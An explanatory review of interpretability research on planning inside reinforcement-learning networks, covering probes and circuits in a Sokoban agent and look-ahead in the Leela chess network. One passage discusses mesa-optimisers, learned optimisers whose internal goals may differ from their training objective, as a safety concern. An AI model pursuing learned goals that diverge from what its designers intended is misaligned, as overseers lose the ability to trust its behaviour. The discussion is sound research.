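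There is experimental evidence that animals use strategies that mimic planning. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports an experiment in which, after a reward, animals tended to choose the action that commonly led to the place where they had found it. Stimulating or inhibiting their dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived did not affect the next choice. The paper's explanation is that the animals used rewards as evidence about a hidden state and did not revise the value of each action from trial to trial.

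### What the frozen network had learned

Wang and colleagues knew of the objection and examined the influence of trials several steps back. They argue that this influence rules out a model-free alternative. It does rule out the four-rule agent, but older trials have the same gradual influence on the latent-state agent.

Li (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, tested the remaining possibilities by fitting four families of strategy to the choice probabilities of networks trained in the same general way. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model matched the probabilities trial by trial, and the match improved with more training.

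*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* reached a similar result by plotting how each event shifted a network's preference. The shifts resembled those of an agent that infers which room is good, not those of a model-based learner. They differed slightly from the inferring agent's because the network's record of past inputs distorted its inference. The paper used new networks, not the ones from 2018, but the simplest reading is that the frozen network had learned to track the better room and respond with a stored choice.

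This is unsurprising given the training, at least in the 2016 version, where the transitions never changed. The network's weights could store which door leads to room A, so the network did not need to work it out on each trial. More varied training might force a network to do more than store fixed answers, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* mentions earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming.

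The same caution applies to revaluation. A change in reward is a good test when training could not have prepared the agent for it. But a network trained on thousands of buildings whose rewards keep moving has met such changes before, so if it adjusts at once, it may be applying a learned rule.

### What a gain from extra computation rules out

Guez and colleagues' main evidence that their Sokoban network does more than recall answers is that thinking steps helped it on harder levels. This evidence avoids one weakness of the two-step task, because the board does not change during thinking steps and so the network can't be gathering new information, as the latent-state agent does. Any improvement has to come from further computation on information it already has.

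That rules out pure recall and a network that finishes its calculation before its first move, but it doesn't show what the further computation is. A network built from small filters may need many rounds of computation to work out which boxes are against a wall or which squares the player can reach. Knowing this would improve its next move even if it never considered a sequence of moves.

An agent can benefit from more computation even when it has nothing to look ahead to. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) show this in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, although that was not their purpose. They prove that in some decision problems, extra computing time can increase an agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof uses a classical result from computer science, that a machine with enough time can answer certain questions that no much faster machine always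 gets right. In the problem they construct, the state is a string of digits, the agent answers yes or no, and the penalty for a wrong answer can be made as large as one likes. Each episode lasts a single step, so no action has any later consequence.

They also prove that a policy with too little computing time can be perfect on a finite set of training tasks, by memorising the answers, and still fail on infinitely many longer tasks.

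Ghugare and colleagues varied computation while holding the number of parameters fixed. Their network applies one recurrent block to the same input N times before acting, so they could increase computation by raising N. They trained these networks without a model on 31 tasks. In some, the agent carries boxes to targets on a 6×6 grid. Others use Lights Out, a puzzle in which the player tries to reach a given pattern by pressing switches that also flip their neighbours. The remaining 25 are navigation and robot-manipulation tasks that agents learn from recorded data.

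Going from one round to ten raised performance by up to ten times on the hard box tasks and the manipulation tasks. In the box and Lights Out tasks, the benefit often peaked at about five rounds, and in navigation it was slight. Ghugare and colleagues then compared the ten-round network with a plain network of similar size and with a ResNet, which on the box tasks had 3 million parameters against 500,000. These are success rates on some of the training tasks at the end of training:

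| Task | Ten rounds | ResNet | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four boxes, moving between neighbouring quarters of the grid | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Four boxes, two of them out of place | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Lights Out, 3×3 | 100% | 84.2% | 0.5% |
| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

On tasks that needed more steps than any in training, the recurrent network beat the plain network in every case and the ResNet in four of six.

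The largest advantage came in Lights Out, but that gain may not come from planning. The order of the presses doesn't affect the final pattern, and a player can find which switches to press by solving linear equations. A network could do a long calculation of that kind without working out where any sequence of moves leads. The box tasks are closer to Sokoban, but there the ResNet sometimes caught up by using more parameters, so repeated computation was not the only way to play well.

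Ghugare and colleagues tested whether more computation helped only because better players collect better data. They trained a five-round network purely on the experience of a one-round network that performed badly. The five-round network did well, so the one-round network's data contained nearly everything it needed. A one-round network trained on a five-round network's experience did worse than one that learned from its own experience. They also replaced the recurrent block with a repeated ResNet block, and most of the benefit disappeared. Extra rounds help only if the repeated step is suited to them, and the gates that control what the recurrent block keeps seem to be important.

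Ghugare and colleagues also measured how much an agent's performance drops when a one-round network takes over for part of an episode. The drop was greatest in the first half, when a mistake is hardest to undo.

This experiment differs from the thinking-time test. Guez and colleagues gave one trained network more time, whereas Ghugare and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of rounds, and each network began every move with a blank internal state. The comparison shows that training produces better policies when each decision allows more computation, but not that any one network would use additional rounds. Ghugare and colleagues acknowledge that their networks spend the same number of rounds on easy and hard decisions.

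A stronger behavioural test for the Sokoban network would change the rules and also give it extra thinking steps. If boxes began to slide two squares at each push, a planner that had detected the change should use those steps to find moves that suit the new rule. But the DRC's weights are frozen and its training never required it to detect such changes, so it might fail the test and still plan competently under the old rules. Training it on many different rules would make the test fairer, but the network could then pass by learning a stored response to each rule.

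## What has been found inside model-free agents that play Sokoban

The Sokoban network's gain from thinking steps shows that it computes something useful while the board is unchanged, but not what it computes. Researchers have since read the network's activations, edited them and traced the weights that produce them.

Bush and colleagues first defined a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. On their account, an agent plans if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and they influence its actions. An appendix compares this definition with those in other fields. Classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that lead from the current state to a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Bush and colleagues' definition differs from the usual one in reinforcement learning only in not requiring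 an explicit world model. Both cover only decision-time planning, so Dyna's replay does not qualify.

### Reading future moves from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues studied DRC(3,3), the network with three layers and three ticks per step, after 250 million training steps. It solved 97.3% of new levels. Their boards leave out the outer wall, so each is 8×8 squares. The network's memory has the same 8×8 layout, with 32 numbers per square in each layer.

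A probe needs something definite to look for. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of information about individual squares, and they chose two kinds:

- The approach direction of a square is the side from which the agent will next step onto it.
- The push direction of a square is the way the agent will next push a box off it.

Both take one of five labels: up, down, left, right, or "never" if the event does not happen again in that level. Suppose the agent will push a box from square 3 of a row to its target on square 5. The push direction is then "right" on squares 3 and 4 and "never" on the rest. Once the box has left square 3, that square's label changes to "never". Because the labels describe what the agent will do, researchers can fill them in only after the episode ends.

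For each label, the probe multiplies the 32 numbers at a square by 32 weights and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the largest sum. The probe has 160 weights in total and uses the same ones for every square, so it can do little planning of its own. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, which shows how much a probe this simple can predict about the agent's future behavior from the position alone.

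Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which rates the probe on each label separately and averages the five ratings. A perfect probe scores 1. Averaging the ratings that they list for each label gives these scores:

| What the probe reads | Approach direction | Push direction |
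|---|---|---|
| Network's final layer, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Network's final layer, 3×3 patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| The board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The board, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A wider patch improves the board probe much more than the memory probe. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores information about each square at that square's own position in its memory.

The board probe is a weak baseline, though, because it sees only one square. It can tell whether a box stands there but not where the walls are, and a more powerful predictor would get more from the position. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a neural network to predict an agent's next five Sokoban moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. The network received either the board and the current action,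 or those together with the agent's inner state. For MuZero, the inner state was the line of play that its search had visited most, and adding it raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Adding the DRC's activations brought only a moderate gain, as did adding those of an IMPALA agent, a convolutional network without memory that Chung and colleagues classed as non-planning.

Chung and colleagues could not tell whether the DRC's activations held plans or only a description of the board that was easier to learn from than the image. They trained their agents for 25 million steps, a tenth as long as the agent Bush and colleagues probed, which may also have limited the gain. Predicting an agent's moves well also does not show that the agent plans. By running the DRC and IMPALA agents inside an accurate learned model of the game, Chung and colleagues predicted both agents' moves better than they predicted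 MuZero's moves from its plans.

The form of the DRC's plan may explain part of the difference from MuZero. Bush and colleagues also tried probes that read a whole layer of memory and predict the agent's move up to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than the same probes applied to the board, so the network seems to store its plan as something more like a map with arrows than a timed list of moves. The map gives the route for each box but not which box moves first, and predicting the next five moves requires that order.

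This does not quite fit a definition of a plan as a sequence of actions. The arrows for any one box form a sequence, so the network meets the first condition for each box separately. Whether it has a plan for the whole level depends on how it orders the boxes, which the probes do not show.

### How the routes form and change

Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows at successive ticks to see how the routes developed. Some routes grew forwards from a box, one or a few squares at a time. Others grew backwards from a target until they met a box or a route coming the other way. Several routes could grow at once. A search from both ends is called bidirectional, and it can be efficient because each half has to cover only part of the distance.

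In some examples, a route also appears and is then replaced. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it that way would have sealed the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target, which was the only one that one of the boxes could reach. Within five ticks, the arrows for the other box pointed to a different target.

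This is the paper's main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and Bush and colleagues present it as qualitative. The examples come from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the network detects a bad route in ordinary play. The network might have changed its route because it predicted that the first one would fail, or a stronger pattern might have displaced a weaker one for some other reason.

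Some of the examples come from boards unlike any in training. When a new wall appeared across a planned route, the arrows moved to a different route over the next few steps. This resembles Tolman's detour experiments, except that the network's input shows the new wall, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. When a wall vanished and opened a shorter route, the arrows changed in some levels but not in others. On boards without an agent, the network still drew routes from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the finished plan later disappeared. Memorised responses to familiar positions would not easily explain these results.

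Bush and colleagues then measured the effect of thinking time. They held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. At each tick, they scored how well the probes' answers matched what the agent eventually did. The scores rose over these ticks in all three layers, which shows the network converging on its later choices. Separately, the agent solves more levels after thinking steps, which shows that those choices are also better.

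In another test, the agent needed more thinking time when the consequence of a move was further away. The agent starts each level beside a box that it can push straight onto a target at the mouth of a corridor. The push earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. Bush and colleagues built 80 levels for each corridor length. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no thinking time when the corridor was two squares long, two thinking steps at ten squares and three at fourteen. In the examples with the longest corridors, the arrows at first pointed into the near box. The route to the far box then grew back along the corridor, and when it reached the mouth, the arrows changed so that the agent would push the near box aside.

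This is close to what we would expect if the network evaluated moves by their predicted consequences, because the first move changes after the network has represented the later move that the first would block. The timing does not prove that one change caused the other. To establish causation, the researchers had to alter the network's memory.

### Steering the agent by editing its plan

The weights that a probe learns for a label also give a direction in which to push the memory. If g is the list of 32 numbers at a square and w is the list of weights for, say, "right", then replacing g with

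g′ = g + w

makes the memory at that square look more like "right". If the network uses this information, the agent's behaviour should change to match.

Bush and colleagues tried this on 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and on 200 where it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. The researchers added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and a direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random weights of similar size. The table gives the success rates, in per cent:

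| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control for the most striking figure, 98.8%, varied widely. The five sets of random weights behind the 27.8% had a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have diverted the agent in more than two-thirds of the levels. Almost any strong disturbance along a path may be enough to keep the agent off it. Consistent with this, steering the agent's path worked much less well when the researchers left out the "never" edits and marked only the long path, and the drop was smaller for boxes. The 80.6% for box routes in the final layer is better evidence than the 98.8%, because random weights there almost never worked.

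Another set of 200 levels with the same corridor pattern tests evaluation more directly. Without thinking time, the agent solves none of them. In one version of the experiment, the researchers edited only the target square at the corridor's mouth, adding the weights for the agent stepping through it. The agent then began to solve levels it otherwise failed, still without thinking time. The edit worked very well in the second layer. Although it did not change the near box's square, the agent pushed that box out of the way. So information about a later move can change an earlier one inside the network, which the growing routes only suggested. Bush and colleagues propose that the network detects conflicts between plans in the second layer or on the way to the third.

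They also looked at when these abilities appear in training, saving a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the labels and how many extra levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. This is weaker evidence than the steering results, because nearly everything about a network improves early in training, so two abilities can rise together without one depending on the other.

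### The circuit that draws the routes

A probe combines 32 numbers into one answer and doesn't show how the network computed them. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the numbers one at a time, in the copy of the DRC that had trained for two billion steps. They treated each of the 32 numbers as a channel, a grid with one value for every square of the board, and inspected all 96 channels across the three layers.

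They classified 59 of them as path channels. A typical path channel represents one direction of movement, and a high value at a square means that a box on that square will move in that direction. Twenty path channels do this for boxes, ten do it for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark where the targets, boxes or agent are, eight carry the next move to the output, and they could not interpret the remaining 21.

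Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps away. This separation solves a problem that a single map would have when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second crossing until the first is over, and the information then passes to a short-term channel. The DRC's plan therefore includes only a coarse order of moves.

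To test whether they had sorted the channels correctly, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored values of chosen channels and let the network recompute them from the current board alone. A wiped channel can still take part in the current calculation, but it can't carry a plan from one step to the next. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still cut it by 41.3%.

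Taufeeque and colleagues also tested, over 10,000 moves, whether editing channels could make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes of the earlier kind. Editing the agent channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probes. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

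Since each of these channels has a known meaning, the filters that connect them become readable. If a box on square 3 goes right, it lands on square 4. The network has a filter that takes activity in a "right" channel and adds to the same channel one square further right, and this extends a route forwards from a box. Another filter adds to the square on the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call these plan extension kernels. In a simplified case, a box stands on square 1 of a corridor, its target is on square 7, and the agent must push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6:

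| Stage | Squares active in the "right" channel |
|---|---|
| The box and target start the routes | 1, 6 |
| After one pass | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| After two passes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Extending the route from the box alone would take five passes. Other filters carry activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. These filters have smaller weights, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

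The extension filters contain part of a transition model, because the one-square shift they encode is what a push does to a box. The weights that encode this effect also build the routes that determine the moves. The network therefore uses the effect to choose moves, which was uncertain when the question of such a model first came up. The model is only partial, because it covers where a box goes and which moves a wall prevents but does not predict the next reward or the whole next board.

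Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. These values stop routes from running through walls and remove routes that have gone wrong. On one 20×20 level, the route growing back from the target went straight on at a fork, because the straight filters are stronger, and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall then spread back along the route through the filters that extend routes forwards. This weakened activity in the straight direction until the other branch, which led to the box, took over.

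Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the values at the wall positive. The network then kept its original planned route, which ran through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned square next to a negative one had lost more than half its activity. Making the negative value positive prevented this loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as choosing between routes.

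When a box has two passable routes, the network chooses one through a mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues call winner-takes-all. At each square, every short-term direction channel subtracts from the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction stays active. On a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, the network quickly settled on the first. When the researchers deleted the weights connecting the down and right channels, both routes remained. The long-term channels are not part of this mechanism, so the network can keep a later plan while it chooses its current move.

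Unlike the arrows in the earlier paper, the pruning experiments provide a tested mechanism by which the network drops a route because it would fail. They cover one kind of failure, where the route runs into something. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides to leave one box half-way and move another. They also found that shifting the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason.

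### Larger boards and repeat studies

The network's failures on large boards fit the idea that routes grow by repeated extension. On boards much larger than the 10×10 ones used in training, activity in the path channels faded as a route lengthened, and a plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2. The network then solved a 40×40 version of the level with the fork, which it had failed before, and zigzag levels up to 25×25, where it had previously stopped at 15×15. So the earlier failures on large boards, which more thinking time did not fix, came at least partly from signals too weak to travel the distance.

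The fix is sensitive to the size of the factor. The paper's main text gives it as 1.4, but its appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. On still larger levels, the activity faded again.

To test whether their findings held beyond one network, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically, identifying 28 to 36 box and agent channels in each. All four had extension filters that work forwards and backwards, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic method is rougher than inspection by hand. On the original network, its F1 score for finding the box and agent channels was 0.74.

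In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether teams of AI agents could reproduce the findings of the 2025 paper. They gave the teams a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. The agents ran on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and had no web access. Du and Chung had divided the 2025 findings into eleven parts: four about probing, four about how plans develop and three about steering. Over three runs, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 parts (75.8%). Without two mechanisms that kept agents to their chosen line of research and made them periodically reassess it, the average fell to 57.9%, with the largest drop in the steering findings.

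The models may have seen the 2025 paper in training. But recall alone probably doesn't explain the results, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6.1% to 19.2%, and the teams missed the bidirectional search, which the paper's abstract mentions. Stephen Chung co-wrote both papers, and an AI grader scored the results, with a blinded expert as a check. The study is good evidence that others, starting from scratch, can find readable and steerable plans in such a network. It adds no evidence for the bidirectional search, which is supported by the arrows that Bush and colleagues drew and the weights that Taufeeque and colleagues traced.

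### A value function and a learned optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels, besides recording routes, resemble a Q function, since each activation encodes a preference for one direction at one square. Targets supply positive values and obstacles negative ones, both kinds spread along the routes, and the winner-takes-all contest usually picks the larger value. The value iteration network described earlier also spreads values across a grid from a goal, but unlike the DRC, it was designed to do so.

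The resemblance to a Q function does not extend to path length. A Q function for this game should give a longer route a lower value, because every step incurs a penalty and delays later rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and edited the network's starting memory so that each route was missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary play, the network usually chooses a short route because it completes that route in memory sooner.

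The six extra pushes would add 0.6 in penalties and, with a discount factor of 0.97, reduce the value of later rewards by about a sixth. The agent would lose much less this way than by failing the level. The channels mostly evaluate whether a route gets the box to a target, which accounts for most of the return in Sokoban. The network can fairly be said to evaluate its plans, but it is too strong to say that it estimates their expected return.

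In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for an AI that learns during training to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry that the learned goals could differ from those its designers trained it on. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the DRC is a mesa-optimiser, and that this settles whether such agents exist. They point to its search and to a learned preference that already differs harmlessly from the training reward, because it leaves out the penalty for each step.

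There is good evidence that the DRC searches, since it extends candidate routes, drops blocked ones and selects among the rest. It is less clear whether and where it represents a goal. The network also drew routes on boards without an agent, which suggests that the search serves to connect boxes to targets, whatever the agent can do at the time. But no part of the circuit scores outcomes separately from the search. The targets start routes, and the preference for short ones is a by-product of how fast routes grow. The DRC is a learned optimiser if that only requires searching in the service of some end, but the evidence so far is incomplete if it also requires a represented goal that the search uses. One test would be to edit the channels that mark the targets and see whether the boxes go to the new places.

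### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on other Sokoban networks. A DRC with nine layers and a single tick, which is an ordinary recurrent network without the repeated computation, solved 94.2% of new levels, and thinking steps let it solve a further 5.3% of medium ones. Another network, with one layer and nine ticks, solved 84.9% and gained only 0.8% from thinking steps. Probes could read the two kinds of label in both networks, and edits could steer both agents, although the nine-layer network responded only after the researchers quadrupled the added weights.

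Bush and colleagues also tested a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory. Probes for the push direction improved up to about the tenth layer and probes for the approach direction up to about the sixteenth, which suggests that the network determines the boxes' routes before the agent's own. In two of the four levels they illustrate, a working plan had formed by the tenth layer. But steering worked best in the first layer, where probes predicted the labels less accurately, and it again needed weights four times as large. They call this evidence preliminary. It casts some doubt on Chung and colleagues' use of the label "non-planning" for their IMPALA agent, which was also a convolutional network without memory.

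The evidence is weaker outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Probes for approach direction, which had worked in Sokoban, found little. Probes could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but their scores were relatively low. The decoded paths often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost and changed a lot from step to step. The researchers did no steering in this game, and they had tried other labels before choosing the 16-step one, which raises the chance of a misleading match. They consider the labels rough approximations of whatever the network really plans with.

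Every network in these studies processes information in a grid that matches the board. This layout suits Sokoban because each filter reaches one square in each direction, and everything in the game moves one square at a time. The layout also made it clear to the researchers which 32 numbers to read for each square. Bush and colleagues expect that an agent without such a layout would need probes that read a whole layer at once, and they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Guez and colleagues' flat LSTM, whose memory has no grid, did not benefit from thinking steps.

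## Look-ahead inside a chess network and the cases where it is overridden

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally plays by tree search, like AlphaZero, but its policy network can also choose moves without search. A Lichess bot that played this way reached ratings above 2600, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024).

Like AlphaZero's network, this network learned to match the visit counts of tree searches. It is therefore a distilled planner rather than a model-free agent, so studying it cannot show that rewards alone produce planning. It can show whether a network that copies a planner's choices also does some planning of its own, which is unknown for Ruoss and colleagues' transformer. The training didn't explicitly require planning, because the visit counts concern only the move to be played now, and a network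 might match them by recognising patterns.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists in every layer. It scores each move using the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The lists for those two squares are therefore a natural place to look for information about a move. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that, in another chess network with one list per square, features for tactics such as forks were most active on the squares involved.

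### Future moves on their own squares

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move is the key move, the pawn capture is the reply, and the rook move is the follow-up, which is the third move counting both players.

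Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not, since quick pattern recognition is less likely to be enough for these. The reply also had to be easy to predict, so that the correct follow-up was clear. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the reply lands on the same square as the key move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The results therefore concern difficult tactical positions, and the researchers do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

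Their main method was activation patching, which tests whether particular numbers inside a network affect its output. For each puzzle, they made a copy of the board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that ruined the key move according to Leela but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the key move's probability fell, the original numbers for that square had held information that mattered to the output.

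They measured the fall in the key move's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability. In the early layers, the altered square had the largest effect because it was the only difference between the boards. In the last layers, the key move's landing square had the largest effect because the network computes the move's score from it. In between, the follow-up's landing square became important. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most important of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by an average of 0.55, which would take 50% to 37%. In the example, whether Leela puts a knight on g6 depends on information stored at h4, where a rook will land two moves later.

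That information has to reach g6 to affect the choice. Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares that sets how much information passes from one to the other. Leela has 360 heads with 4,096 weights each. In head 12 of layer 12, the weight that carries information from the follow-up's square to the key move's square was the largest of all in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the minority of puzzles where the key move and the reply land on different squares, zeroing the other weights had the larger effect.

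Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. A "rook head", for example, links squares that a rook could travel between. In puzzles with more than three moves, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the type of piece making the follow-up move from passing on information from that move's landing square. Other squares could then no longer use these heads to register what the piece would attack from there. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while the same change to heads for other piece types had little effect.

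Finally, they trained a probe to identify the follow-up move's landing square from the network's activations. It was correct 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The filter made this accuracy possible by removing puzzles that Leela failed and those with unpredictable replies.

A sceptic could say that h4 is already important before the knight moves, so Leela might mark it as a good place to attack without working through the sacrifice. The test on piece-movement heads is the best answer to this objection, because it concerns what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached. It still doesn't show that Leela works through the moves in order. Jenner and colleagues have no precise account of the algorithm, and they tested look-ahead along one line but not whether Leela compares several.

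### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the same network and followed lines up to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained network. Seven moves is therefore about the limit of what these methods can detect.

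The effect of patching a future move's square also depended on the type of puzzle. It was strongest when the opponent had just captured on the square the player moved to and the player's next piece landed elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. It was small when the player's next piece landed on the same square as the opponent's reply. This roughly held whether the pattern came at the start of the line or later, which Cruz takes as a sign of a general mechanism that the network reuses at different depths. But a mechanism tuned to such patterns might also be sophisticated pattern matching, and Cruz acknowledges that his results can't definitively separate the two.

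Cruz also looked for evidence that Leela compares lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. From about four million puzzles, he selected 609 in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two different key moves and could predict how each line would continue. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often raised the odds of the other line's key move. This suggests that Leela looks ahead along both lines. It is weaker evidence that one line affects how the network works out the other, because move probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises those of its rivals. The effects were small, and each group of puzzles he analysed contained only 36 to 111.

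A later Leela network, BT4, seems to evaluate candidate moves largely separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* identified the 100 internal features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average. If Leela scores each move by the line that follows it and compares the scores only at the end to pick the highest, it is doing a simple form of search.

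The same paper describes a position where BT4 gets an easy comparison wrong. White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns that plays no part in the checkmate, the mating move rose to 91.7%. Switching off the internal feature that registers this pawn had almost the same effect. The paper attributes the error to the network giving too much weight to defence.

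### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that errors of this kind are common in the network Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used the logit lens, which cancels the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and reads off the move the network would then play. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. They call these forgotten puzzles.

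In one example, the player can win by giving up a rook on g4. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, and the last column gives the network's estimate of the chance of winning after the move.

| Move | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Final output | Chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook captures on g4 (correct) | 71.7% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% | 97.9% |
| Rook to f1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 16.9% | 40.4% | 0.8% |
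| Rook to h1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5.0% | 23.0% | 0.9% |

Sandmann and colleagues applied the same kind of filter as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct key move had been played, so it could finish the line from there. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution.

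The look-ahead might have failed in these positions, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them. Patching again showed that the follow-up move's square was important in the middle layers. Zeroing the single attention weight again lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

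These tests show that look-ahead is active in forgotten puzzles, but not that it produced every solution that appeared in a middle layer. A rule of thumb such as "consider checks near the king" could sometimes put the right move on top. To find out how often look-ahead was necessary, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected it and the correct move was still on top in layer 13. Cutting the one attention weight removed the correct move from the top in 29.9% of them. Also cutting the corresponding weight in a second head raised this to 44.4%, while cutting each head's most heavily used other weight did so in 7.5%. Information can travel by other paths, so 44.4% is a lower bound. The claim that the network finds the solution by look-ahead and then discards it is well supported for a large share of these puzzles and remains plausible for the rest.

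### A learned preference for safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first until its last processing step. The discarded moves were mostly sacrifices, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a preference for safety. They measured this with terms from Stockfish 8, an old version of the chess engine that scores features of a position with hand-written formulas. They calculated how much each legal move would change a term, such as the safety of the player's own king, and averaged the changes, weighting each by the probability the network gave the move. If a layer gave 60% to a move that raised king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that lowered it by 10, its preference would be 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8.

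The early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats. To test whether this shift caused the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues used positions from ordinary games to calculate which direction in the network's activations strengthened each preference, then pushed the activations the opposite way. They chose the best setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. It was applied in layer 13 and reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. On that set, the modified network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

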